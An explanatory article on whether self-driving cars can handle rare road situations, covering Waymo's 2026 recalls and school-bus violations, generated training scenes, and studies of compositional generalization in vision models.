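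Of the five, the flooding is the closest to something unfamiliar. Geo News reported that an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April during extreme weather. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the road had a 40 mph limit and the car entered the water at reduced speed, so the software may have detected that something was wrong without treating the road as impassable. Waymo then added weather-related restrictions to its maps, and paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Both measures keep cars away from floods without requiring the software to recognise one.

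The June recall followed at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven cars drove between the cones into closed Bay Area lanes on 18 May alone. It also quotes Waymo's filing, which gave two possible causes: the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car could drive into the closed lanes even if it identified every cone correctly.

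Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July, starting with Phoenix. According to Rivers, its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere.

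The police manoeuvre is an example of familiar things in an unusual arrangement. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that no one can pass. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre and was confused when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind. Patrol cars, flashing lights and lane changes are all common in driving data, and together they mean that drivers should stay back.

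The hand-signal recall also concerned things the software could recognise. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, a Waymo car stopped at the line on 8 May after an officer directing traffic signalled it to stop. Something then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. More pictures of officers would probably not have helped, because the car had obeyed the signal when it was visible. The software needed to keep treating the order as valid after the officer disappeared from view.

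None of the five recalls involves an object like an elephant or a child in a dinosaur suit, but this doesn't show that Waymo's cars handle such objects well. Companies tend to issue recalls for failures that form a pattern, and a kind of failure that happens once per 10 billion miles won't form one. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that in June CNN counted hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles, and that Waymo replied that these were largely isolated. The reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because a fleet in world B would also produce mostly isolated incidents.

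### Austin's school buses

The school-bus case is the clearest sign that encountering a situation many times is not enough to ensure that a car handles it correctly. In November 2025, federal regulators published a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped buses, once while a student was still in the road. Waymo had told the district that a software update had fixed the problem, but the district counted at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

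The district also tried to help train the cars to stop for its buses, but that did not work either, according to a March 2026 WIRED report that Koopman cites. A year after the first letter, the problem was still unresolved. In November 2026, the federal safety regulator began examining whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

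Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had called an earlier school-bus violation an "edge case". Whether or not the term fits, once Waymo knew about the problem, it had examples and a precise description of what to look for. The tail calculation doesn't cover failures like this one, which recur after engineers have seen the case and tried to fix it.

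Koopman speculates that end-to-end training is partly to blame, because engineers may struggle to work out which additional data will change an unwanted behavior the network has learned. Waymo has not published enough about the update to test this idea. Cars also drove into closed freeway lanes again after the summer's fix, which looks similar, though the layouts may have differed enough that some of the new incidents were of a new kind.

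### The average safety record

Waymo's overall safety figures are very good and seem to have improved slightly as its fleet grew. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In December 2025, it claimed 91% and 80%, along with 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but that the rate per million miles is falling.

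These figures are compatible with the recalls. Human drivers crash largely because they are distracted, tired, drunk or driving too fast, and software can avoid all of these without handling rare situations well. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not appear in crash statistics, although workers were in some of those lanes. Most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets, and its public freeway service began only in November 2025, so the overall averages are weak evidence of how safely it drives on freeways.

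Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Koopman's figure for the risk of dying in a car crash works out to about one death per 97 million miles. If a fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, the probability of it driving 290 million miles without a death would be about e^(−3), or 5%. A company would therefore need about that many miles without a death to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

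Ideally, all those miles would be driven with the same software. Koopman (2025) points out in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that every update, and every change in where the cars operate, may invalidate earlier experience. He adds that human crash rates vary widely with conditions, which makes the baseline hard to estimate. These objections do more to weaken precise claims, such as a 95% drop in crashes, than the general finding that the cars crash less. With a drop that large, the cars would still crash less even if the baseline were off by a fairly large amount.

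### The case for scale, and Koopman's reply

Baniodeh and colleagues make the most careful case for scale. Their models improved predictably with more data and computation, both on recorded driving and in simulation, and the best models for the task were about one-fiftieth the size of a language model trained with the same computation. They argue that Waymo can turn more training directly into better performance on the road, because models this small run quickly enough for a car. They also found that training on ten miles of other road users' observed travel improved a model as much as two or three miles of the car's own recorded driving, so each trip provides more useful training data.

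Tesla's version relies on the size of its customer fleet. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in 2016 that worldwide approval of self-driving would probably require about 6 billion miles of driving. After that many miles, a fleet in world A would have met each rare kind about 60 times, but in world B, 55% of rare encounters would still be of a new kind.

Fleets are also growing. According to a headline that accompanies Hogan's article, Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, more than four times the number it recalled in November. This would shorten the time between encounters with each rare kind of object by the same factor, which would help a great deal if encounters are 100 million miles apart but very little if they are 10 billion miles apart.

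The best argument for scale is that a fleet may not need to encounter every kind of object. If a model trained on ladders, mattresses and surfboards can also handle a Christmas tree, thousands of kinds effectively become one, and a road that looked like world B behaves like world A. The scaling studies do not test whether models can generalize this way. That depends on how well vision models recombine what they have learned, which we cannot determine by counting miles.

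Koopman replies that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, and that companies found this out after spending tens of billions of dollars. He accepts that they only have to catch enough of them for the remaining risk to be acceptable, but he thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. In the meantime, he notes, they rely on remote staff to help with cases the software can't handle. He gives no calculation for that estimate, and Waymo's crash figures suggest that the remaining risk is already lower than that of human drivers by some standards.

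Koopman's point about change is harder to answer with more miles, because new objects and customs keep appearing and many are local. His examples include the chairs people put in the street to reserve parking spaces, and Anthrocon, a Pittsburgh convention where many visitors dress as animals. A company's cars could drive a billion miles in Phoenix without encountering either.

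## Can generated scenes fill the gaps?

Engineers can generate images of people dressed as animals and train a self-driving system on them, even if their cars have never recorded anyone dressed that way. This helps only if someone thinks to generate the right cases and the images resemble what the car's sensors would record.

### Three ways to make a rare example

The simplest method is to cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into a real road image. The software records where the object goes, so nobody has to label it. But the edges and lighting rarely match, as with the elephant pasted into the living room, and a detector may learn to spot the edges instead of the object. Image generators can now paint the object into the scene, which blends it in better but makes the label less certain, because the generator may paint something other than what the engineers asked for.

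A simulator builds the whole scene from 3D models. Engineers choose every position, speed and light source, and the scene responds to what the car does. But to include a person carrying a Christmas tree, someone has to model the person, the tree and how the person walks while carrying it.

A learned world model is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes change over time and as the viewer moves. Engineers can use it to generate a pedestrian in a dinosaur suit without building a 3D model of one. Unlike a simulator, though, it doesn't provide an exact record of what is in the scene, and engineers have to trust that the shapes and movements it generates are right.

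### Training a detector on painted objects

Ordinary training teaches a detector to treat unlabelled objects, such as a sofa in the road, as background. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) tests whether synthetic objects painted into training images can correct this. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues gave detectors one extra label for anything unfamiliar and trained them on thousands of painted examples.

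The team asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene, such as a penguin, and used a list of 90. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, painted them into photographs from the NuImages driving dataset, either over an existing vehicle or onto an empty patch of road. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a written description, then checked each result. If it found the requested object, it drew a tighter box around it. If it found nothing, the team's software dropped the box. If the generator had painted another car instead of the requested object, the software restored the original image. This happened with 1,307 of the 9,952 cars that the generator painted over.

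The resulting training set had 10,702 images containing 82,197 ordinary objects and 15,604 painted ones. The team used it to fine-tune three detectors, including a version of Grounding DINO, and tested them on real photographs of unfamiliar objects. The scores measure average precision, which also penalises false detections. The best earlier result in the comparison came from a detector that used text prompts to search for unfamiliar objects, with no special training.

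| Real test images | Best earlier method | Best detector trained on painted objects |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 48.5% | 57.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 22.7% | 29.4% |
| Fishyscapes | 22.7% | 39.2% |

The three new scores came from two detectors. A large detector that works from images alone scored best on RoadObstacle, and the retrained Grounding DINO scored best on the other two.

A second comparison better isolates the effect of the painted objects. The team trained one detector on the original images and another on the painted ones, then counted how many real unfamiliar objects each found.

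| Real test images | Objects | Found after ordinary training | Found after training on painted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 | 474 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 | 419 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 | 1,245 |

On RoadAnomaly, training with painted objects cut the detector's false detections from 6,772 to 1,222 but didn't help it find more objects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary detector, which had no label for unfamiliar objects. The team counted every box it drew as an unfamiliar object, so many of its "false" detections were presumably real cars. On RoadObstacle, the detector trained with painted objects still drew 471 false boxes, almost one for every object it found, which would be far too many if each one made a car brake.

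The team also trained a detector with VOS, an older method that generates unfamiliar objects only as numbers inside the network. That detector found 16 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle. VOS trains a detector to classify the boxes it has already drawn, so it can't recover an object the detector never drew a box around.

### What the painted objects taught

The detectors also found kinds of objects that had not been painted into their training images. Twenty of ChatGPT's 90 kinds appeared in the test images, so Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 from the training data and trained the detectors again. The largest drop they report was 3.6 percentage points, for Grounding DINO on LostAndFound. Removing 20 kinds that were not in the test images lowered the same detector's score there by 4.1 points, so the drop seems to come more from reduced variety than from the absence of the exact objects.

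However, all three detectors had already trained on large general image collections. Two had trained on COCO, which includes elephants, dogs and sheep. The painted objects may have taught them to report things they could already recognise in other settings, which is useful but easier than learning to detect something new.

Accurate labels mattered much more than the number of examples. A quarter of the painted objects produced most of the gain, but without the tighter boxes, the score on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. Leaving 2,741 painted objects unlabeled cut Grounding DINO's score on RoadAnomaly from 29.3% to 20.1%, because the model was again learning to treat such objects as background.

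The detectors got slightly worse at ordinary objects. Their scores fell by 0.9 points for pedestrians and 3.5 for bicycles. In this comparison, the generator had painted over more than a third of the labelled bicycles, so having it paint onto empty road instead would probably avoid the loss for bicycles.

The study provides less evidence about the Christmas tree and the costume. About two-thirds of the 90 entries on ChatGPT's list are animals, including the okapi and the platypus, and none is a person wearing or carrying something. The list does include gorillas, pandas and a "monster", so the training might teach a detector to label a child in a gorilla suit as an anomaly. That would be better than reporting the pavement as empty, but the car would lose the information that the anomaly is a child.

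### The Waymo World Model

Waymo's World Model generated the T-rex suit and the elephant that the company showed in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce both camera and lidar data in the format of its own cars' sensors. The company argues that a simulator trained only on a fleet's own recordings is limited to what that fleet has encountered, while Genie 3 has learned about elephants from videos recorded elsewhere.

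Engineers can control the World Model in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the scene's layout, including the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can describe in words a change such as fog or nightfall, or an entirely invented scene. The published examples include several familiar things in odd arrangements, such as furniture balanced on a vehicle and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

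Waymo says simulating such scenes prepares its cars for them and creates a more rigorous safety benchmark. But it published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. The announcement doesn't give the share of pedestrians dressed as a T-rex that the cars detected, or compare a car's driving before and after practice on generated scenes. Waymo's low crash rates don't show whether the generated scenes helped, because they reflect the whole system and would look much the same either way.

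One of the examples was a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Three months later, Waymo issued a recall over flooded roads. The recall shows that a company can generate a hazard without having taught its cars to handle it. It is not strong evidence against generated scenes, because Waymo has not said whether it used that scene, or others like it, to train or test its cars.

### Near misses in Michigan

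The most impressive published figure for generated driving data is a 90% improvement in safety, from a 2026 study led by the University of Michigan, but it concerns a different problem, controlling the car's movements. The researchers trained the control software on simulated near misses as well as crashes. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* quotes Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test track, as saying that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. Near misses also give the software examples of how to avoid a crash.

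Near misses also make it easier to estimate risk. If events are independent, the relative error in their estimated rate is about 1/√N, where N is the number of events. Ten crashes give an error of about 32%, and 10,000 near misses give 1%. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes a similar argument more formally and proposes adding near misses wherever a model estimates a high probability of a crash. The extra precision helps only if near misses develop in the same way as crashes. The number of near misses also depends on how they are defined. The same paper cites a large study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes, a ratio closer to ten to one than to the thousand to one in the example above.

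The Michigan team tested its approach at Mcity. The university reports a 90% improvement in "the vehicle's safety performance", or "up to 90%" in a photo caption on the same page. It doesn't define the measure or give the baseline, so the figure may not mean 90% fewer crashes. The group's established method at Mcity surrounds a real test car with virtual vehicles trained to create difficult situations. This tests how the car responds to other vehicles' manoeuvres, such as a sudden cut-in, but not whether it can recognise a pedestrian behind a tree.

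Liu's warning about a "seesaw problem" applies to unfamiliar objects. Engineers find a fault and train on simulated variations of it, but later find another form of the same fault or a new one. The drop in the bicycle scores after training on painted objects is a small example. After training on each batch of generated cases, engineers therefore need to test the system on ordinary driving as well as on the cases the batch was meant to fix.

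### Who chooses what to generate?

A generator can produce combinations that no car has encountered, but it can't identify which of the millions of possible combinations a car will handle badly. Ilyas and colleagues let ChatGPT choose, which takes little effort, but its choices included many tapirs and no ladders. Waymo's engineers can write prompts, but only for combinations they think of.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two tools, one for finding a model's failures and one for generating scenes based on them. The first, Meteor, looks through recorded driving for failures, proposes an explanation, and searches for similar scenes to test it. In the company's example, the proposed explanation is that a model gives too little attention to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. The second tool, Genario, then generates such obstacles in different shapes, sizes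 and positions, in daylight, darkness, rain, snow and fog.

This procedure is sensible and could find combinations that no engineer would have listed. But the account comes from Mobileye itself, includes no measured results, and presents the procedure as an answer to the learning problem that the company's own executives described. Mobileye also says that Meteor doesn't pursue "black swan" events, combinations so rare that they essentially never repeat. Meteor might find the tree carrier as one of many partly hidden pedestrians, but it couldn't find a failure that has no similar examples in the recordings.

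### Do generated scenes look real to the sensors?

Engineers call the difference between generated and real conditions the reality gap, and it has several parts that need separate checks. One is how other road users behave. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, from 2023, compared a simulated roundabout with police records of the real one. The crash rates were close, at 1.25 per 10,000 km in the simulation and 1.21 in reality, but this doesn't show whether the simulated cars would look realistic in camera images.

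Simulators also differ from reality in how the car itself moves. *A Curriculum Approach to Reduce the Dynamics-Related Reality Gap* describes driving software trained in a simple simulator and then a more realistic one before it controlled a real car. The researchers did not model sensor noise or uncertain perception, and their real-world test covered one controlled merge.

For unfamiliar objects, the sensor data matter most. Ilyas and colleagues found signs of a gap even between sets of real photographs. Cityscapes images came from the same country and camera setup as LostAndFound, and adding them to the training data raised two detectors' scores on LostAndFound by 3.3 and 4.3 points but did not improve the third's. Longer training made Grounding DINO better at detecting ordinary objects but worse at detecting real unfamiliar ones, possibly because it was fitting the training images too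 closely.

Generated lidar data is harder to check. Genie 3 may have learned from videos what an inflatable dinosaur suit looks like, but ordinary videos contain no lidar readings. The World Model has to infer how laser light would reflect from the fabric, and Waymo probably has few real recordings to compare with the result. Generated data would be most useful for objects with little real data, but its accuracy is also hardest to check for those objects.

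Waymo could measure part of this gap with data it already has. The World Model can turn ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data, and Waymo's cars record both kinds of data together. Engineers could feed in only the camera footage from a real drive and compare the generated lidar with the lidar the car recorded. They could then run the car's detector on both versions and count how often its detections differ. To test costumes, they would need real recordings of people wearing them, which a few volunteers in a car park could provide.

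### Testing on real cases

The purpose of realistic sensor data is to improve detection, so the direct test is to train a detector on generated cases and measure how well it detects real ones that engineers kept out of training. Suppose a company has recorded 400 separate encounters with people carrying large objects. It trains one detector on its ordinary data and a second on the same data plus generated examples of such people, then adjusts both to give the same number of false alarms per hour.

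If the first detector misses 30% of the carriers and the second misses 20%, the difference is 10 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent, its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 400 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 40 encounters the standard error would be nearly 10 points, and the same result would prove little. Counting several frames of one encounter as separate cases would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

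A third detector, trained with the same number of generated scenes of ordinary pedestrians, would show whether the benefit came from the carried objects or just from more images. A fourth, trained with real scenes of pedestrians carrying objects, taken from a separate collection, would show how many generated examples match one real example.

Ilyas and colleagues came fairly close to this design, since they tested on real objects and trained a comparison detector without the painted ones. However, they compared training settings by their scores on RoadObstacle, RoadAnomaly and LostAndFound, so those images were not fully held out.

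Engineers could also test a detector on a kind of object left out of its training data. They would train one detector on generated people carrying ladders and mattresses and another on generated people carrying Christmas trees, then test both on real people carrying Christmas trees. If the first did as well as the second, that would suggest that generated scenes can prepare a detector for carried objects that engineers didn't anticipate.

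## Can vision models recombine parts they already know?

A model shows compositional generalization if it correctly handles a new combination of parts or attributes that it learned in other combinations. A detector with this ability could learn about people from ordinary pedestrians and about trees from ordinary streets, then handle a person carrying a Christmas tree without having seen an example of that combination.

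A model that could recombine known parts would need far less data. For the earlier pedestrian described by six factors, engineers would need examples of 131 values instead of 6.9 million combinations. Yuille and Liu argued that vision needs such reusable parts, and newer experiments measure how far neural networks learn them.

### A grid with missing cells

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, arrange two attributes in a grid, with n values along each side. Each value appears in k combinations during training, which fills n × k cells, and the team tests the network on the rest. With n = 3 and k = 2, an invented grid of people and clothes would look like this:

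| | Coat | Raincoat | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Training | Training | Test |
| Teenager | Test | Training | Training |
| Child | Training | Test | Training |

The team's own pictures were simpler. They included coloured handwritten digits (Colored-MNIST), a heart in different sizes and orientations, plain solids, irregular outlines that the team made (FSprites), and computer-generated animals against different backgrounds. Another dataset, MPI3D, has photographs of real objects.

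The team trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch to name both attributes. They picked the version of the network that scored best on the test cells, which made the test easier. A company can't do this for a case it has never recorded.

With n = 3 and k = 2, the network was almost always right on the combinations it had trained on. Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on new combinations, although in every dataset it fell by only 3% to 17% for at least one attribute.

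Accuracy on the handwritten digits fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. This is probably because each digit was missing in one colour. If the training images contain no red 7, the rule "red things are not 7s" is always right in training and always wrong in the test. Similarly, a network trained on the invented grid would treat a sheet as evidence that the image does not show an adult. So a gap in the data can teach the network a wrong answer, which can do more harm than leaving it without one.

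### More images or more combinations?

Adding more images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. The team increased the training images from 7,500 to 30,000 for two of the datasets, and went up to 120,000 for two others, but accuracy on new combinations stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones.

This test was harsher than it looks, because the team used k = 1. If every 7 is red and every red digit is a 7, the images can't show whether the label "7" refers to the shape or the colour, however many there are. The MPI3D photographs are fairer evidence, because there the team used k = 2, so the data did separate the two attributes. More images still brought no improvement.

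Training on more combinations helped. With the number of coloured-digit images held at 60,000, accuracy on new combinations rose from 66% when each digit appeared in 4 of 10 colours to 95% when it appeared in 8. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, scored 71% and 94.5%, so the choice of network mattered much less than the number of combinations.

Accuracy also rose when the team added values and kept k the same. This is more surprising, because the training data then covers less of the grid. At k = 2, going from 3 values to 10 cuts the covered share from 67% to 20%. This may be the paper's most encouraging result for driving, where the covered share is always tiny. It suggests that recording many kinds of carried object could help even if each one appears with only a few kinds of people.

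A robot experiment suggests the same. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned a third of the commands that its vocabulary allowed and then tried the others. Its success rate on the new commands was 85.1% with 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but 29% with 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The smaller vocabulary also came with fewer training commands (16 instead of 60), so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

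Training data can also lack a particular combination of category and viewpoint. For example, they may include buses and overturned cars but no overturned bus. Madan and colleagues studied unseen pairs of category and viewpoint in 2021, and Uselis and colleagues cite that study as earlier evidence that the structure of the training data is critical.

### What changes inside the network

The last layers of an image network turn each picture into a list of numbers, or code, from which a simple classifier called a readout produces the labels. A representation is linearly factored if the code for a combination is the sum of one code for each part:

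code(child in sheet) = code(child) + code(sheet)

To measure how closely a network fits this description, the team calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distance from the codes to the sums of their parts) / (squared distance from the codes to their average)

A score of 1 means the sums reproduce every code exactly. As the training data covered more of the grid, the networks went through three phases.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a readout trained on all combinations | Accuracy on new combinations | Codes |
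|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Under 80% | About chance | Tangled |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | Partly factored |
| Over 75% | 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | Largely factored, with R² above 0.8 |

In the middle phase, the codes contain enough information to tell a child from an adult, but how the codes for the two differ depends on the clothing. A readout can account for this only if it has trained on every combination of age group and clothing. A network could therefore score perfectly on a test of whether it encodes "child" and still fail on a child in a sheet.

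### Why two combinations per value could be enough

If the codes are linearly factored, engineers can calculate a missing one:

code(child in sheet) = code(child in coat) + code(adult in sheet) − code(adult in coat)

If the three known codes are (1, 3), (4, 7) and (3, 4), adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels out the adult and the coat. The fourth code must therefore be (2, 6), and a readout can be set up to recognize it before any camera has recorded such a child.

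Uselis and colleagues prove that, with codes like these, two training combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. For 100 kinds of people and 100 kinds of clothing, that means 200 of the 10,000 combinations, or 2%. Their proof arranges the training combinations in a ring. The first kind of person wears garments 1 and 2, the second wears garments 2 and 3, and so on, until the last wears garments 100 and 1. To find the code for a missing combination, engineers can follow the ring from its person to its garment, alternately adding and subtracting the codes between them.

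The cells must form one connected set. Suppose adults and teenagers appear only in coats and raincoats, while children and toddlers appear only in sheets and dinosaur suits. Every value appears twice, but nothing links the two groups. Adding any vector to the codes for adults and teenagers and subtracting it from those for coats and raincoats would leave the code for every known combination unchanged. It would change the calculated code for an adult in a sheet, so the data can't determine that code. The ring avoids this problem, but the algorithm published with the proof requires only that each value appear in at least two combinations, which doesn't guarantee a connected set.

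The recorded combinations must be connected, but each value doesn't have to appear in two of them. Engineers could record all 100 kinds of people in a coat and one adult in all 100 garments. This takes 199 cells, the minimum for a connected set, and most values appear only once. Errors also build up less than with the ring. Any missing code can be calculated from three known ones, whereas the longest route along the ring in one direction combines 99. If the known codes have independent errors of equal size, combining three gives an error about 1.7 times that of a single code, while combining 99 gives one about ten times as large as a single code's.

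The proof makes a small error by treating the ring's 200 equations as independent. Only 199 are, because the codes of the odd-numbered cells around the ring add up to the same total as those of the even-numbered cells. The result still holds, because the missing equation affects only how a sum is divided between person and garment, and another step in the paper determines that division.

The proof also assumes that every training cell has the same number of images and that the value codes are nearly all independent of one another. With 100 values for each attribute, independence requires codes at least 199 numbers long. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can fail as the number of values grows.

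The largest gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem assumes the network already has a factored representation. In the experiments, networks developed one only after training on more than three-quarters of the combinations. A network trained on 2% of them would still be in the first phase, learning shortcuts. Two combinations per value may therefore be enough for a network to use a factored representation it already has, but they are far too few for it to learn one.

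### Why the codes should also be at right angles

Standard training fits a boundary between the labels rather than calculating missing codes by adding and subtracting. That boundary can be wrong even when the codes are perfectly factored. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) derives the properties the codes must have for this kind of training to succeed.

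They set three requirements. Divisibility means that the readout can produce every combination of labels, so some possible code would be labeled both "child" and "sheet". Transferability means that a readout trained on any permitted subset of combinations labels every combination correctly. Stability means that retraining on a different permitted subset doesn't change the readout's probabilities for any picture.

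Together, these requirements force the codes to be linearly factored and orthogonal, so changes in different attributes move the code in perpendicular directions. With two kinds of people and two garments, the codes for the four combinations must form a rectangle.

When a boundary can separate two labels, standard training moves towards the boundary with the widest margin on both sides. That boundary normally depends on the few codes closest to it. If it must stay in the same place whichever subset the readout trains on, every code has to lie exactly at the edge of the margin. The codes for adults then all lie on one flat surface, and the codes for children on another parallel to it. Changing a person's clothes moves the code along its surface, and changing an adult to a child moves it straight across the gap, so the two changes are at right angles.

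Otherwise, a readout can mislabel a new combination. For example, a model might encode an adult in a coat as (0, 0), a child in a coat as (4, 0), an adult in a sheet as (3, 2) and a child in a sheet as (7, 2). These codes are factored, because the sheet always adds (3, 2). But a readout trained on all but the adult in a sheet will put its boundary at 2 on the first axis, halfway between the adult in a coat and the nearest child. The adult in a sheet is at 3 on that axis, so the readout labels them a child. If the sheet had added (0, 2) instead, the readout would have labeled the adult correctly.

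Uselis and colleagues prove this only for attributes with two values each, and only for two kinds of training subset: any subset with just over half of all combinations, or a starting combination plus the combinations that differ from it in one attribute. They also call stability an idealization. A car needs the right label, or at least a safe path, and can tolerate slightly different probabilities after each retraining, so codes may be useful even if they don't form a perfect rectangle.

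According to the paper, 1 + m(n − 1) well-chosen combinations can be enough training data for m attributes with n values each, or 199 for the 100-by-100 grid. For the six-factor pedestrian, the same method takes one starting scene plus one for each remaining value of each factor, or 126 scenes out of 6.9 million combinations. The codes need at least one number per attribute, however many values each attribute has. These lower limits for ideal codes show what is possible in principle, not what current networks need.

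### How close are CLIP, SigLIP and DINO?

Instead of training a vision model from scratch, a company can start with a large general model that has already learned from a huge collection of images. Such a model might already have factored codes. Examples include CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone.

Uselis and colleagues found that even LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, contains few or no examples of plausible pairs such as "melted apple" and "tiny seat." They tested several pretrained models by keeping each one fixed and training a small classifier on its codes. The table gives the accuracy on new combinations in FSprites, the dataset of irregular outlines.

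| Model | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| CLIP (large) | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| DINO (large) | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

Pretraining helped, but all three models still needed varied combinations, and even DINO made errors when only 7% of the grid was missing. The outlines are deliberately difficult, and results were better for some everyday attributes. When the team calculated the parts' codes from two combinations per value, as in the theorem, the best model for each dataset got at least one attribute right more than 90% of the time. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes, but no model was perfect.

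The 2026 paper measured the structure of the codes directly, in many versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Adding up the parts explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the codes (an R² of 0.4 to 0.6), compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions for different attributes were close to perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

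Models with more strongly factored codes also did better on new combinations after their readouts had trained on 10% of the grid. That fits the theory but doesn't show that factoring caused the better results, because a generally better model might score higher on both measures. To test this, researchers would have to change how factored one model's codes are while keeping everything else the same.

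### Does scale solve the problem after all?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that scaling up the data and the model is enough, even for the simplest kind of neural network. The first version, from July 2025, had a firmer title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

Each of their artificial tasks combined a few modules from a larger set, where a module is a table of weights. Adding up the chosen tables produces a small network, and the model had to reproduce that network's output from a description of the modules. Choosing 3 modules out of 16 gives 560 sets, and each module's strength could also vary.

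With enough training tasks and a large enough model, predictions for held-out combinations were almost perfect, with R² between 0.95 and 1.00 (measured here on the model's answers, not its codes). The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can solve such tasks without memorising every combination, using a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules.

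The two groups mean different things by "more data". Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations, whereas the failed attempt by Uselis and colleagues added more images of combinations already in the training data. When Uselis and colleagues added new combinations or values, their networks improved too. Both groups found that coverage matters. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell when a module was missing from training or when the modules fell into unconnected groups. They prove that unconnected groups can make the right answer impossible to determine, for much the same reason as in the example of people and clothes.

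Redhardt and colleagues also found that a few very common modules did not hurt performance, but a few rare ones noticeably reduced it. They suggest that a network can memorise a module that appears only a few times in its training data. Driving data resemble the harmful case, because ordinary pedestrians are common and people in dinosaur suits are rare. A few hundred varied recordings of people in costumes would therefore help more than extra miles with the usual mix of scenes.

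Findings differ on whether larger models generalize better. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks consistently did if they had enough data. Uselis and colleagues tried vision transformers of several depths and widths and found no overall advantage over ResNet-50, but they tested a much narrower range of sizes. Their problem was also harder, because a vision model first has to find the parts in the pixels, while Redhardt and colleagues' model received an unambiguous description of the parts, sometimes in scrambled form.

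An older language study, *-CFQ* (2020), falls between the two positions. It tested models that translate questions into formal queries. More training data kept reducing errors, but new combinations remained difficult at every training set size.

### Giving each object its own code

Researchers can also design the model itself to separate a scene into parts. An object-centric model represents the scene with a small number of vectors, called slots, each meant to describe one object. An ordinary vision model instead produces a vector for every patch of the image, and the next stage has to group the patches that belong to the same object.

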